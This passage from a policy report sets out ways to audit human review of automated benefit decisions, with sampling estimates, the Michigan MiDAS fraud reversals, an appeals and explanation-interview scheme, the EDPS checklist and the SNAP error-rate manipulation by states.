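To estimate how many real decisions are wrong, which seeded errors do not measure, the office draws cases at random after reviewers have finished with them. Other staff then decide these cases without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. At 40 minutes each, 1,200 cases take 800 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. In Office A, about 53 of the 1,200 decisions would turn out wrong. That puts the final error rate at 4.45%, give or take about 1.2 points, or between roughly 3,900 and 6,700 wrong decisions a year. If the auditors found no errors, as they should in Office B, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25%, or 300 cases a year.

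The auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly decided 2% of the cases that the office had got right, they would count about 23 correct decisions as errors, on top of the 53 real ones. A third person should examine every case where the auditors' decision differs from the original.

If the office has kept the system's output for each case, it can make a second estimate of the detection rate from real errors in the same sample. The sample contains about 60 wrong outputs, of which reviewers will probably have corrected about 18, so this estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

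To estimate *f*, the office can decide 200 of Office A's 2,940 overrides again from scratch, which takes about 133 hours. About 61% should be right. Correct overrides then make up 1.5% of all cases, and dividing this by the 30% detection rate gives a system error rate of 5%, the same as in the random sample. If reviewers had instead caught 60% of the seeded errors, the calculation would give a system error rate of only 2.5%, half the rate in the random sample. The most likely explanation would be that the seeded errors were too easy to catch.

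All these calculations assume that a case has a right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. Whether a reviewer should treat this as unfair depends on the standard of fairness, and the software's provider and the employer may not share one. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to establish that automation bias led the reviewer to a wrong decision. Hardship payments raise the same difficulty. The office can measure how often two people who decide the same case independently agree, and whether each can defend the result, but it should not count every disagreement as an error.

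### What staff involvement changed in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency had to re-examine a very large number of fraud findings. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS computer system identified supposed fraud and assessed penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement. The agency's announcements do not describe how MiDAS worked, but most of the errors in cases that did involve staff came from applying a fixed rule.

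The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the final results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

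The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Investigators may have helped reduce errors, but we can't conclude from these figures that they halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and the program may have referred cases with stronger evidence. We also can't calculate the investigators' detection rate, because the table leaves out people they cleared, who received no penalty.

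A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

Even with an investigator involved, 44% is a very high share, and wage averaging explains much of it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, shows that the agency had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases it reviewed. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed quarterly averaging. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some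 reversals show only that fraud was not proven.

Investigators who accepted averaging as the agency's method would have seen nothing wrong with these cases. Seeded errors would not have revealed the problem either if their writers also accepted averaging. Whoever decides the audit cases should therefore work from the statute, as with test cases for the software.

### Review times and appeals

The time a reviewer spends on a case can show that a review was nominal, but it cannot prove that a review was meaningful. Someone who approves a 30-page file in 40 seconds has not read it, but someone who takes 40 minutes may have been away from their desk. Auditors should look at the full distribution of times, because an average of 15 minutes may combine many one-minute approvals with a few long investigations. Records of which documents the reviewer opened also help.

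Such records might have settled a dispute in Michigan. The state said a person had reviewed every fraud flag since August 2015, but Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved doubted this. John Philo, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, said the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically.

Appeals are easy for an auditor to examine because somebody else has already re-examined the case. But the number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of errors. In Michigan, appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from those years, about 7% of the total. When the agency reviewed the cases nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may fail to object because they do not know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. It recommends also testing whether people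 can use the procedure and checking whether a different person re-examines the case.

The share of appeals that succeed is hard to interpret because some succeed on new evidence. Michigan's administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them in one year, but hearings often brought out facts the agency had never seen. The auditor should sort successful appeals by whether the decisive evidence was already in the file, which would mean the reviewer missed it. When the claimant produced it only at the hearing, the auditor should check whether anyone had requested it earlier.

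### Asking staff to explain past cases

An agency can have a low error rate and still be unable to explain its decisions. To test whether staff can explain them, an auditor can ask each of 20 reviewers to explain three past cases, including one more than a year old. Reviewers have 20 minutes per case and may use the agency's records, but may not call the supplier. Two auditors separately score the explanations against the decision record and the statute.

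| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | "It refused the claim", or an account that contradicts the record | The deciding fact, but not where it came from or how the system used it | The data, their source, the rule and the calculation |
| What legal ground does the outcome rest on? | None, or the wrong one | The right provision, but not what it requires | The provision and what it requires |
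| Why does that ground apply to this person? | A repetition of the system's result | Some of the person's circumstances, but not the decisive one | The decisive fact and the evidence for it |

In the case of the woman with the joint account, a reviewer might say "her savings were €12,000 and section 14 sets a limit of €10,000." If they also describe the bank record and the rule, they might get four points for the first two answers, but they get none for the third unless they consider whose money it was. An average would hide this gap, so the auditor should report the share of cases that score two points on every question. With 60 cases, that share has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at best.

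A fluent reviewer may invent good reasons for a decision. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible option. Staff can do the same with a single decision. To catch this, the auditor can misstate the outcome in one of the three files, for example by presenting an award as a refusal. A reviewer who explains why the refusal was right is inventing reasons, because there was no refusal. The auditor should explain the test afterwards.

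This scoring scheme is a proposal, and nobody has shown that staff with high scores catch more errors. It measures whether staff can give people a true account of why they were refused, which the agency owes them anyway.

### What the EDPS checklist can measure

The EDPS published its checklist on human intervention for EU institutions in May 2026. The checklist has no pass marks, and the EDPS does not intend it as a formal test of compliance. Some items produce a number, while others only confirm that a policy or a course exists.

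| Checklist item | Can an auditor measure it? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate as a performance indicator | Yes | The number and type of errors behind the rate |
| Record and analysis of all overrides | Yes | The share of overrides that were right |
| Agreement between reviewers | Yes | Whether the second reviewer saw the first one's conclusion |
| Planted anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded | Yes | Who wrote them and how often each was caught |
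| Maximum workload per shift, average reaction time | Yes | The full range, not just the average |
| Periodic tests without the system | Yes | How the results compare with the right answers |
| Sample of decision logs, such as 10% | Yes | The number of cases and whether anyone decided them afresh |
| Authority to halt the system without reprisal | Partly | When someone last used it and what happened to them |
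| Reasons that users can understand | Partly | Scores from explanation interviews |
| Training on automation bias and ethics | Attendance only | Detection rates before and after the course |

An agency that follows the suggested 10% sample could check too many cases or too few, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked, not on their share of the total. In Office A, deciding 10% of cases afresh would take 8,000 hours and measure the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, which is more precise than the office needs. In an office with 500 cases a year, a 10% sample is 50 cases, and the margin of error would be nearly 6 percentage points.

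The EDPS, like Green, thinks that a system that needs frequent human intervention should not be used until its developers have fixed it, even if reviewers catch most errors.

Langer and colleagues place checklists and experiments at opposite ends of a range. A checklist is cheap, but oversight that does not work may still pass it. An experiment provides real evidence but takes money and expertise, and its results may not apply elsewhere. They suggest adding an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear. For decisions that can leave someone without income, an agency should test whether reviewers detect errors even if its oversight meets every item on the checklist.

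### Who should hold the results

A measurement becomes less reliable when the people it judges control it. In the US food stamp programme, SNAP, states decide who receives benefits and then re-check a sample of their decisions to calculate their own error rates. These checks cover benefit decisions in general, not specifically automated ones. According to the Justice Department, the federal government paid bonuses to states that reported the lowest or most improved error rates and could fine states with high rates.

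The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general audited this process in 2015. The office later told a Senate committee that all eight states it visited had used private consultants or internal committees to remove errors instead of reporting them. Virginia admitted introducing bias into its case reviews. Legal Newsline reports an allegation that the state trained its quality control staff to "use whatever means necessary" to reduce the error rate.

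Seven of the eight states with the lowest reported error rates in 2014 had been clients of the same consulting firm, according to Agri-Pulse. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* states that the department found problems with the data in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national error rate for 2015. The inspector general recommended that the federal agency or a third party review the cases, if this was worth the cost.

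Each way of measuring human review has its own weakness.

| Measure | How people can game it | Safeguard | Who should hold the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Change trivial details, or override at random to reach a target | Set no target; check whether overrides were right | Managers, with totals published |
| Seeded errors | Warn colleagues, or plant easy errors | Use new errors each time, modelled on real ones | An audit unit outside the department under test |
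| Fresh decisions on random cases | Replace awkward cases, or explain errors away | Let the auditor draw the sample and settle disputes | An external auditor |
| Review times | Leave files open | Check which documents the reviewer opened | The audit unit |
| Appeals | Make appealing difficult, or settle strong cases quietly | Count settlements; ask refused applicants why they did not appeal | The tribunal or ombudsman |
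| Explanation interviews | Rehearse answers, or send the best staff | Choose staff and cases at random | An external auditor |

Reviewers should see their own results on seeded errors so that they can learn from them. Their line managers need only the team's results. Some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores on test images, which gives screeners a reason to learn those images instead of looking for threats.

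External auditors can also become too close to an agency that keeps hiring them. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit the terms of people who oversee automated systems and to publish the results of tests of human oversight. A small agency that cannot afford an outside firm could exchange auditors with a similar agency, provided each agency's auditors can lawfully read the other's files.

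The agency should decide before the first test which results would require action. The ICO's toolkit calls for documented target accuracy rates and tolerances. An office might commit to suspending automated savings refusals if reviewers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors, or if the audit finds a final error rate above 3%. Office A would fail on both measures. Without limits set beforehand, its managers could still present the 1,800 errors that reviewers corrected that year as a success.
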